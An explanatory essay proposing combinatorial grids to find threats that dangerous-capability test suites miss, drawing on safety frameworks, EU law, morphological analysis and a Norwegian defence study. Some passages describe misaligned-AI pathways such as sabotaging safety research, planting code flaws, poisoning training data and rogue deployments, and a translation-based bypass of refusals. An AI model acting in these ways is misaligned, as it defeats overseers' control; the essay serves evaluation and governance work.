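# Combinatorial enumeration of threat parameters to audit gaps in dangerous capability evaluations

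## Why a set of dangerous capability tests can miss a threat

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a destructive cyberattack. Developers of the most capable models run a suite of these tests before deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Each test represents a threat that somebody thought of. Combinatorial enumeration of threat parameters is a proposed way to look for threats that nobody thought of, or that nobody tested. An auditor lists the possible actors, capabilities, levels of access, targets and deployment contexts, forms every combination, discards the impossible ones and checks the rest against the suite.

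Dangerous capability tests take three main forms. In an automated task, the model attempts questions or exercises that software marks, which gives a success rate. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model and judge how good that help is. In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model, and another attempts it without. The difference between their results estimates uplift, which is how much the model raises an actor's chance of success, or the scale of harm, over what the actor could do anyway. Automated tasks are easy enough to repeat on every new model. Uplift trials come closer to measuring the real risk, but they need recruits, supervision and time.

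Success on one of these tests shows that a model has a capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a demonstrated capability as a lower bound, because the model may be able to do much more. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for discovering and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one common class. Researchers on Project Naptime later built better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model), and the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts.

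In that case the testers had listed the right threat but tested it weakly, and more effort on the same test corrected the error. More effort on existing tests won't reveal a threat that has no test. The results table has no row for that threat, and a hurried reader can easily take its absence for good news.

### How test results reach a release decision

Developers explain in a safety framework how they use test results. A safety framework is a company policy on catastrophic risk that typically names capability thresholds, the safeguards each threshold requires, and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

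Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to run a comprehensive assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Staff wrote up the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold. If it was, the company could deploy it under the existing safeguards. If staff could not show that it was, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and adopt stricter safeguards.

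That rule is cautious because doubt counts against release, but it applied only to the two subjects with thresholds: CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and autonomous AI research. Anthropic put destructive cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" without a threshold. It left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, reasoning that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. Both choices may have been sensible, but a model could have become far more persuasive from one release to the next without producing any result that the release procedure required Anthropic to consider.

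The thresholds also specified the kind of attacker. The lower weapons threshold concerned individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, and the higher one concerned moderately resourced state programmes. A well-funded private group with trained scientists fits neither description. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the stronger attacker as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which includes such a group. It is hard to say how much the older tests would have revealed about this kind of attacker, because help that is useless to a novice may be very useful to someone with a laboratory.

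### The completeness assumption

Tests that find no dangerous capabilities can justify releasing a model only if their designers thought of everything that matters. For misuse tests, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators must be able to identify and address every threat vector that malicious actors could exploit. Otherwise, the evaluators' own failure to do harm with the model does not suggest that attackers would fail too. This condition can be called the completeness assumption, though Barnett and Thiergart do not use that phrase. They thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would overlook important threat vectors or fail to elicit the model's full capabilities.

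Part of the argument is that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, which has money and specialists whose skill outsiders can only guess at. Evaluators do have privileged access, for instance to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose that advantage if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Models learn from different material than people do, and in a different way, so their abilities may not come in the combinations that human experts expect. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also trained on genomic data and identifies biological threats that people have missed. A list of threats based on human experience would not include these.

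A developer cannot guarantee that a set of tests covers every threat, because nobody can list everything an attacker might invent. The developer can rely instead on the weaker claim that the omitted threats carry little risk, but that claim needs its own argument because those threats are untested.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, required the company to make a compelling case, for each capability threshold, that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models and that no threat model outside its evaluations posed substantial risk. A threat model describes who could use the model to cause harm, by what route and against whom. The policy defines threat models as combinations of actors, attack pathways, model capability bottlenecks and types of harm, which are close to the parameters a grid would use. But it does not explain how to generate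 the combinations or how to tell when the list is long enough.

Other companies had promised less. Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk identification the median was 16%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks tend to start from fixed categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattack, and define no process for identifying other risks. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a team gets no credit for a wide but undocumented search for new threats, though outsiders couldn't check such a search anyway.

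### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic has since dropped the commitment. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, still listed as current on an Anthropic page updated on 2 December 2026, does not require the company to show that untested threats carry little risk. Instead, it requires Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report must state the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threat models and cover at least these four: production of known types of chemical and biological weapons, production of novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision in most cases.

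Readers can now learn how Anthropic chose its threats, but the company no longer promises that the choice was wide enough. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, analysed the whole February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. GovAI also warned that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

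The first of the new reports, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), explicitly limits its scope to a small number of "particularly salient" catastrophic risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a bolder claim about one of them, misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend), in a section headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". This heading explicitly states the completeness assumption as a claim to defend.

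Anthropic's defence rests on eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws planted in code and poisoning of later models' training data. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that Anthropic divides the expected harm from misalignment that arises on its own into harm through these eight pathways and harm by any other route. Anthropic then argues that the second part is low. The post's author found this unsatisfying and thought the argument amounted to Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways and come up with these eight.

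Combining parts of different pathways on the list suggests what a more systematic search might add. One pathway is a rogue deployment that persists undetected inside Anthropic's own systems, and another is a model that undermines decisions within a major government. The action from the first and the location from the second give a rogue deployment that persists inside a government, which does not appear among the eight headings. It may be too improbable to matter, or Anthropic might file it under an existing heading. Someone filling in a grid of actions and locations would have had to record which was the case.

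### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks from such models. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria.

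Signing is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

Officials enforce the Act itself, and companies usually show that they obey it by following the Code. Officials gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission says that during the year before, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical talks with them about how they assess risk. The office can now also request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever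 is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Access to models is the power most relevant to gaps in testing, because an official who can evaluate a model can try a test that the developer left out.

California's law SB 53, by contrast, may discourage developers from specifying which threats their tests cover. It makes large developers publish their frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues note, provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A precise promise about test coverage is therefore riskier for a company than a vague one.

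### From Zwicky's box to an audit of tests

Searching by combination is much older than AI safety. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist, promoted it as the "morphological approach" for about forty years until his death in 1974. *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) describes the method. The analyst states the problem, lists the parameters that might matter, gives each a range of values, and builds a box in which every cell holds one value from each parameter. With five colours, five textures and three sizes, the box has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 cells. The analyst then examines every cell, including those that would never have come to mind, which Zwicky called "complete, systematic field coverage".

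In one use of the method, he crossed a list of energy forms with itself to consider every possible conversion before looking for new kinds of engine. Ritchey extends this to three stages with five forms of energy at each stage, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 chains. For example, the chain from chemical to thermal to kinetic energy describes a combustion engine that spins up a flywheel.

The coverage is complete only for the parameters and values that were listed. If nobody thought of weight as a parameter, none of the 75 cells will include it. Ritchey grants that the output is no better than the input, but he adds that a group quickly notices sloppy definitions when it has to compare the values with one another.

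Carried over to AI evaluations, the parameters are the actor, the capability, the level of access, the target and the deployment context. One value from each makes a configuration, which is one possible threat, and all the configurations together make the grid. A gap is a configuration, or a pair of values, that could occur and that no evaluation in the suite tests. No published audit appears to have crossed all five parameters in this way, so the procedure as a whole is a proposal, although its parts come from established methods in policy analysis, software testing and risk modelling. It has five steps:

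1. Choose the parameters and their values. An invented example grid, small enough to work through by hand, has five parameters and 768 configurations.
2. Judge every pair of values for whether the two can occur together, and discard each configuration that contains an impossible pair.
3. Place the existing evaluations on the grid, according to what each one actually tests.
4. Measure how many of the consistent combinations the suite covers, and find a small set of further tests that would cover more.
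5. Decide which of the remaining gaps carry enough risk to deserve a new evaluation.

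## Choosing the parameters and their values

The choice of parameters limits which gaps an audit can find. If no parameter covers the language an attacker writes in, for example, the audit will miss a suite's failure to test different languages. No rule guarantees a good choice, but analysts who have built grids for governments have learned what makes a grid usable.

For a defence study in 2007, a small group of experts set out to classify every external security challenge Norway might face. Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, explains that they began by asking who could threaten Norway, what that actor would want, how it would go about it and what it would need. The answers became four parameters: actor (four values), goal (four), method (eight) and means (six).

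### Rules for a usable grid

Johansen takes the criteria for good parameters from a guide by Maria Stenström. Good parameters are meaningful, about equally important and independent of one another, and they have many connections. Parameters are independent if none repeats another, so naming the actor does not determine the target. Independent parameters can still be connected, meaning that some of their values rule each other out. A lone amateur, for example, has little chance of stealing the weights of a well-guarded model. These conflicts later shrink the grid. A parameter that has none multiplies the number of configurations without helping to remove any.

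Some overlap between parameters can be worth keeping. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a 1990s Swedish study of bomb shelters. One parameter was where to build, and one of its values was "only largest cities". Another was the aim of the policy, and one of its values was the same quality of shelter for everybody. Those two values contradict each other, and some modellers would have removed the overlap at the start. Ritchey thinks this would have hidden a real conflict between a feasibility study and a government programme. Overlap is less useful in an audit of AI tests, where it mostly makes one threat appear in two places and inflates the number of gaps.

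The values of a parameter should cover every possible state and overlap as little as possible. Johansen recommends fixing the two extremes first, then filling in the middle. The most comprehensive actor on the Norwegian list was a state and the most limited was an individual. The group chose networks and business enterprises from the unlimited possibilities in between. These values aren't perfectly distinct, since "individuals" included groups of individuals, which can be hard to tell from a network.

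Nobody can name every actor, so an exhaustive list often needs a value such as "none of the above". Ritchey's software requires one whenever a value of one parameter is compatible with no value of another. In an audit, if cases keep falling under "none of the above", that is a sign that the list lacks a value. Ritchey advises keeping dubious values at this stage, because the consistency check will show whether they have any plausible use.

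When a group disagrees about how finely to divide a parameter, Ritchey provisionally accepts the longer list. The analysts can merge neighbouring values later if they always judge them alike. They should split a value that is too broad to capture differences that matter elsewhere in the grid. In an audit of evaluations, they can decide whether to split a value by asking whether its two halves would need different tests.

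### Actors

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of attackers in 2024 as part of a report on protecting model weights from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, later applied the same scale to the theft of research techniques. It has five tiers of "operational capacity":

| Tier | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
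| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but much better access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
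| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The tiers rank operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. The top cyber powers can run more than a hundred fourth-tier operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach the fifth.

RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. That grouping suits security planning, but an auditor of evaluations should separate the two, because a disgruntled researcher may be able to use a version of the model without safeguards, while a gang outside the company cannot. RAND's scale also measures skill at breaking into organisations, so a trained virologist working alone would rank near the bottom.

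*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five each. A virologist working alone, for example, would score high on knowledge and low on organisation.

Historical cases suggest that the attributes vary separately. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. But Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme, which puts a non-state group in the top financial tier.

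Two sample profiles show how the details of a threat affect the choice of test. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone with little money. This person already has much of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang suggests recruiting participants with real expertise and testing whether the model helps with planning. The second is a criminal group of five that uses AI well but knows little about its targets. For this group, the better test is whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions. A developer that called both "moderately capable actors" might run the same test for each.

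An auditor cannot use all six attributes as separate parameters, because they give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles, and crossing those with the other four parameters of the example grid would produce 2.4 million configurations. A workable compromise is to keep one actor parameter with a few values and define each value by its tier on each of the six attributes. These definitions still need care. For example, Zhang describes the criminal group's fluency with AI as "intermediate" but assigns it the tier called Advanced in its profile.

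### How developers describe attackers

Zhang also surveyed the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of an attacker connected with CBRN weapons or cyberattack. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker, and apparently neither did xAI. Anthropic described several attackers for CBRN weapons but none for cyberattack.

The other descriptions vary widely in precision. Magic, a small developer of coding models, specified an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind described "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and well-resourced states for cyberattack, but gave no figures for either.

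Policies define even the weakest attacker differently. For weapons, Amazon's is someone who is not a subject expert, G42's is someone with introductory biology, and OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background. Two developers could both report that their models give novices no dangerous help, but mean people with different levels of expertise.

The vagueness also leaves testers without guidance on practical choices. Whether a test should count one success in five attempts or one in a hundred depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has. Zhang reports that the UK AI Security Institute found higher success rates on cyber tasks when models had larger computing budgets, so a test with a small budget may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

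The survey covers only misuse, and some companies may have revised their policies since April. It also describes only what the policies say about attackers, and a developer with a vague policy may still specify the attacker precisely when it designs a test. Zhang would like an independent body to record the attacker assumed in each evaluation in a public registry, arranged by attribute and tier, so that readers could see which tiers developers had tested and where gaps remained. This registry would provide part of the audit, but only for the actor parameter.

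The example grid has three human actors. The lone novice has no specialist training and little money. The criminal group, which represents any organised non-state group, including terrorists, has several skilled members who can buy equipment and hire help. The state programme has large teams, long time horizons and legal cover. A graduate researcher working alone fits none of these, so a real audit would add a lone expert. The example omits this actor to keep the grid small, since adding it would raise the number of configurations from 768 to 960.

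### Threats with no malicious user

RAND's tiers and Zhang's attributes describe only people, but some threats have no human attacker. An AI agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, or destroy a company's records while trying to follow an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports in its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that some safety policies distinguish such inadvertent risks from deliberate misuse.

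One solution is to define the actor as whoever or whatever starts the harmful course of action, and to include "the model itself" as a possible value. Misuse by people and harmful behaviour by the model then fit on one grid, and an auditor can check whether the suite tests both against the same targets and in the same contexts.

The solution has a drawback: a single value covers both the agent with its own goal and the agent that blunders, and these need different tests. An auditor who cares about accidents should split the value in two. A separate grid for misalignment would allow still more detail, because all eight pathways in Anthropic's August risk report would fall under this one actor value and differ only in the other parameters.

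### Access

The access parameter ranges from using a public chat window to possessing the model. According to Zhang, the biggest change comes when anyone can download the weights. Until then, a developer can watch how people use the model, update its filters or shut it down. Afterwards, users can retrain the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot see what they do or take the weights back.

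A second way to divide access is by how much of the model's inner workings a person can reach. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a person sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to different words. White-box access adds everything else, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

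Charnock and colleagues' levels describe the access given to outside evaluators. An evaluator with black-box access may receive a version of the model that never refuses, while an attacker with the same access gets the public version with its filters. The levels also don't match the way companies sell access. RAND's category of public deployment includes ordinary questions, word probabilities and fine-tuning by customers, which Charnock and colleagues would put at three different levels.

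The example grid separates the public interface from the fine-tuning interface because a customer who can retrain a model may be able to weaken its safety training. The third value is downloadable or stolen weights. These belong together if the question is what the holder can do with the model. But anyone can download open weights, while stealing closed ones takes a capable attacker, so an auditor who examines both open and closed models should split the value. The fourth is developer-internal access, which covers staff and the systems they run, often before release.

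When the actor is the model itself, access means where the model is running, such as on the developer's public service or, after a theft, on a stranger's computers.

### Capabilities, targets and contexts

The obvious starting point for capabilities is the list of domains that developers already agree on. The Frontier Model Forum names three: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes automating AI research. Every member's policy covers at least two of them. The list omits persuasion, as did Anthropic's earlier commitments.

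An auditor who copied this list would carry the developers' omissions into the audit of their tests. MIT's AI Risk Repository collects more than 1,700 risks, which is far too many values for one parameter but useful for spotting a missing domain. The example grid uses four capabilities: cyber offence, biological or chemical weapons assistance, persuasion, and autonomous operation (carrying out long tasks without human direction). It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, and Zhang found that developers also say little about attackers in that domain.

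No comparable standard list exists for targets. The Norwegian grid didn't need one, because Norway was the target in every configuration. In cybersecurity, the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis describes each attack by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. SaferAI's risk models also include a target. FEMA, the US emergency agency, defines a catastrophic incident by its effects on population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale and government, which is close to a list of possible targets.

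FEMA's list omits the AI developer, whose weights and research are valuable to thieves and whose systems a misaligned model might sabotage. The example grid has four values: individuals, firms, infrastructure or the public at large, and the developer's systems. The third is very broad and would have to include governments, so the grid could not single out rogue deployment inside a government, a case that Anthropic's eight headings leave out.

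The nearest existing list of deployment contexts is RAND's set of five environments in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service, and installation at another organisation. These mostly describe who holds the model, which the access parameter already covers, and omit what the model can do. The example grid therefore divides context by what the model can do, into chat without tools, one agent with tools, and a team of agents, which may behave differently from a single agent.

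### The example grid

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Lone novice; criminal group; state programme; the model itself | 4 |
| Capability | Cyber offence; biological or chemical weapons assistance; persuasion; autonomous operation | 4 |
| Access | Public interface; fine-tuning interface; downloadable or stolen weights; developer-internal | 4 |
| Target | Individuals; firms; infrastructure or the public at large; the developer's own systems | 4 |
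| Context | Chat without tools; one agent with tools; a team of agents | 3 |

The grid has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 configurations. In one of them, a criminal group uses the fine-tuning interface to adapt a single tool-using agent for cyberattacks on firms. In another, the model itself, running internally at the developer as part of a team of agents, acts autonomously against the developer's systems. The Norwegian grid also has 768 configurations, by coincidence.

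### What a missing parameter hides

None of the five parameters records language or country. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that such omissions are common because teams in a few countries write most safety benchmarks, in English and with their own laws and institutions in mind. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model describes and the one that uses the system.

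Gaikwad ran a small experiment to see whether the gap still existed. It used 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A translation program put the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second model judged whether each response was unsafe. The model gave no unsafe responses in English. Across the other five languages it gave 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%, with at least five in each.

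The result is suggestive, but it rests on little data. No native speaker checked the translations or the judgements. Gaikwad reports a probability of about one in 800 that chance alone would produce such a difference, but the calculation treats the 375 attempts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The experiment also measured how often the model responded unsafely, not how much real help it could give. Gaikwad dropped a further 25 requests about copyright because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics. A model may both refuse less and be less capable in some languages, so only a capability test in those languages would show the net effect on danger.

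There is less evidence about non-Western settings than about non-English languages. Translating an English request does not add the slang, local politics or religious references that a real attacker might use. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that draws on queries from 155 African experts and found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. He also cites MM-ART, which reports up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English exchanges. Because these differ in both language and length, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

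Other fields have made the same mistake. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it included, and repeating it more carefully on the same group would not have revealed the error.

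Adding language to the example grid shows how a missing parameter hides gaps. Suppose language has four values: English, another language with plentiful training text, a language with little, and a mixture of languages. The grid grows to 768 × 4 = 3,072 configurations. An English-only suite that tested 100 configurations would cover 13% of the original grid but only 3% of the larger one. The original five-parameter grid hid this gap because an English test also counted as a test of the same threat in other languages, such as Swahili.

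Language also fits the rules above poorly, because it barely constrains the other parameters. Most actors can write in most languages, using translation software if necessary, so the consistency check would discard few of the new configurations. An auditor with limited time could leave language out of the grid and repeat a sample of the tests in other languages. If the results differ, the grid should include language.

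Evaluators can check any suspected omission the same way, by comparing two cases that share a configuration but differ in the detail the grid ignores, and seeing whether the results differ. Someone still has to suspect that the detail matters, and Gaikwad argues that this usually takes familiarity with a setting where it does. People from outside the developer, and from outside its home country, are therefore most useful at this first step, while the parameters are still easy to change.

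## Judging which combinations are consistent

Some of the 768 configurations in the example grid cannot occur. For example, a chatbot without tools cannot carry out a long task unaided, so a suite that never tests for this has no gap there. An auditor should remove such configurations to avoid reporting gaps that do not matter, but removing too many will hide gaps that do. In Ritchey's procedure for deciding which to remove, called cross-consistency assessment, the auditor compares only two values at a time.

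### Why it is enough to judge pairs

If two values cannot occur together, a single judgement about that pair rules out every configuration that contains both. In the example grid, each pair of an actor and a level of access appears in 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 configurations, one for each combination of capability, target and context.

Suppose a grid has N parameters, and parameter i has vᵢ values. The number of configurations is the product of all the values:

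configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

The number of pairs is a sum, with one term for every two parameters:

pairs = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over all i < j

This sum has N(N − 1)/2 terms, or ten for five parameters. In the example grid, six terms leave out the deployment context and contribute 4 × 4 = 16 pairs each. The other four include it and contribute 4 × 3 = 12 pairs each. The total is 96 + 48 = 144 pairs, so 144 judgements are enough to sort the 768 configurations.

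The saving grows with the grid. Ritchey gives these figures for grids in which every parameter has four values:

| Parameters | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

At five minutes per judgement, an audit team would need 12 hours for the 144 pairs and 64 hours for the 768 configurations. The pairs are also easier to judge, because each involves two parameter values instead of five.

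### How an assessor works through the grid

An assessor starts with two parameters and asks whether they constrain each other directly. If they do not, the assessor keeps every pair of their values as possible and moves on. Ritchey insists on the word "directly" because people tend to mistake a connection that runs through a third parameter for a direct one.

Suppose a developer's public interface offered only one agent at a time. The limit comes from the interface, so an assessor should mark the public interface as inconsistent with a team of agents. The assessor should not also mark the lone novice as inconsistent with a team, even though novices mostly use the public interface, because that would rule out a novice who downloads open weights and runs a team of agents at home. Ritchey finds that beginners often make this mistake, looking for conflicts between every two parameters until they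 have ruled out configurations that are possible.

When two parameters do constrain each other, the assessor checks whether each pair of their values can coexist. Ritchey's main example is a model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. It has the same dimensions as the example grid, with 768 configurations and 144 pairs. The group of fire chiefs and engineers judged, for example, that a service with a full preparedness plan could not have staff with only basic training.

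Ritchey wants an outside facilitator with no stake in the result to ask these questions. A developer's evaluation team has a stake when it audits its own tests, because it will never have to test the configurations it rules out.

Each pair gets one of three marks: possible, borderline or impossible. Zwicky, who worked by hand, used only possible and impossible. Johansen mentions a five-point scale as an alternative, but Ritchey warns against finer distinctions than the group's knowledge can support. Ritchey allows extra flags, such as "wild card" for a pair that emerging technology might make possible.

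The assessor also labels the ground for each exclusion. Ritchey distinguishes three grounds, and they are not equally suitable for an audit:

| Ground | What it means | Ritchey's example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | The definitions contradict each other | Shelters only in the largest cities, with the same shelter quality for everybody | Sound, if the definitions are |
| Empirical | Science or experience rules the pair out | Preventing an earthquake | Sound only if AI cannot change the fact |
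| Normative | The pair is possible but undesirable | Specialised equipment for crews without the training to use it | None |

Normative exclusions make sense for planners, who can decide not to do something foolish. Attackers may do foolish things anyway, so "no sensible criminal would try that" is no reason to remove a threat. Even for planning, Ritchey advises in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) that normative constraints be used with care and clearly labelled.

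Finally, the assessor writes down the reason for each judgement before anyone forgets it. Clients will ask why a pair is impossible and ask for an example of a pair the group left open. Ritchey warns modellers that they will be in serious trouble if they cannot answer confidently.

### Three exclusions in the example grid

The example grid has three impossible pairs:

| Excluded pair | Reason | Configurations that contain it |
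|---|---|---|
| Lone novice; developer-internal access | The novice is by definition an outsider, and internal access is by definition access that the developer grants to staff | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |
| Autonomous operation; chat without tools | The model can only reply, so a person has to direct and carry out each step | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| Biological or chemical weapons assistance; the developer's own systems | Such weapons harm living things, and the target is computers and data | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |

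These add up to 160, but seven configurations contain two of the pairs, so they are counted twice. Four combine a novice, internal access, autonomous operation and chat, one for each target. The other three combine a novice, internal access, weapons assistance and the developer's systems, one for each context. The exclusions therefore remove 160 − 7 = 153 configurations and leave 615.

The case for excluding lone novices with internal access depends heavily on how the table defines those terms. A developer's receptionist may have no technical training and still be able to use an internal model, and an outsider might steal an employee's password. Under the table's definitions, the receptionist isn't a lone novice and the thief doesn't have granted access, so neither appears in the grid. A real audit would need to add a value for lone insiders and another for stolen credentials, or mark the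 combination of novice and internal access as borderline.

Other pairs look odd but have to stay. Persuasion can be used to attack a developer's computer systems because employees hold the passwords, and a criminal group can get internal access by bribing somebody. In a 2022 overview, Ritchey asks assessors to keep an open mind about combinations that at first seem impossible, or "just plain weird". These combinations deserve particular attention in an audit because a team that chose its tests by intuition probably skipped them.

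The 615 surviving configurations are 80% of the grid. Ritchey reports that most grids keep between 1% and 10%, which would be at most 76 here. The example keeps more because it excludes only three of 144 pairs. A high survival rate is not a fault in itself, and Ritchey notes that it is common in scenarios of the distant future, where little can be confidently ruled out. An auditor could reach 10% only by excluding dozens of pairs on much weaker grounds. The Norwegian defence study did exclude a large share of its pairs, and its later history shows some of what can go wrong.

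### The Norwegian defence study

Johansen works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, known as FFI. The grid that he and a group of experts built in 2006, for the defence study of the following year, had these values:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor | State; network; business enterprise; individuals |
| Goal | Regime change; political concessions; military exercises or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
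| Method | Military control of the whole territory; military control of part of it; denial of access to an area; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attack on infrastructure or population; economic force; criminality |
| Means | Large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other means |

The 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations contain (4 × 18) + (4 × 14) + (8 × 6) = 176 pairs. After the group had judged them all, only twelve configurations were left, or 1.6%. Johansen then merged those that resembled each other into six scenario classes, which the armed forces could use as a framework for planning:

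| Scenario class | Configurations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state seizes part of the country with large forces to win political concessions |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state uses smaller forces to seize territory, deny access to an area, or strike infrastructure or people |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state makes threatening military moves or applies economic sanctions |
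| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or an individual attacks infrastructure or people |
| Criminality | 2 | A business or an individual breaks the law for profit |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state exercises its forces or gathers intelligence |

An invasion of the whole country is missing from this list because the group had marked the pair of "state" and "military control of the whole territory" as impossible, which Johansen admits may seem surprising. The group reasoned that only Russia might have a motive, and that Russia would need so long to assemble the forces that Norway and NATO could put a defence in place first.

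That empirical judgement about the Russian army also removed regime change, the most extreme goal in the grid, from the list of threats. Nobody had marked it as impossible for a state to seek regime change in Norway. But the group had decided that regime change was consistent with only one method, control of the whole territory. Once no actor could control the whole territory, no actor could bring about regime change either.

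The auditor can detect this kind of knock-on effect with a simple check. After the assessment, they list every value that appears in no surviving configuration and ask whether anybody meant to remove it. The list would have contained regime change and control of the whole territory for the Norwegian grid, and it is empty for the example grid.

### What the later revisions changed

*Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging* (Johansen, 2022), a report on the third revision of the scheme, finds that two events soon after the six classes were defined fitted the scheme well. Russia's attack on Georgia in 2008 matched the strategic attack class. The terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011, in which one man bombed the government quarter in Oslo and shot people at a youth camp, matched one of the twelve surviving configurations on every parameter.

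Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 did not fit the grid, which had no value for forces that hide their connection to a state. At first nobody could say for certain who the soldiers were, what they wanted or whether a military attack was taking place. The consistency check could not have added the missing value, because it only removes configurations.
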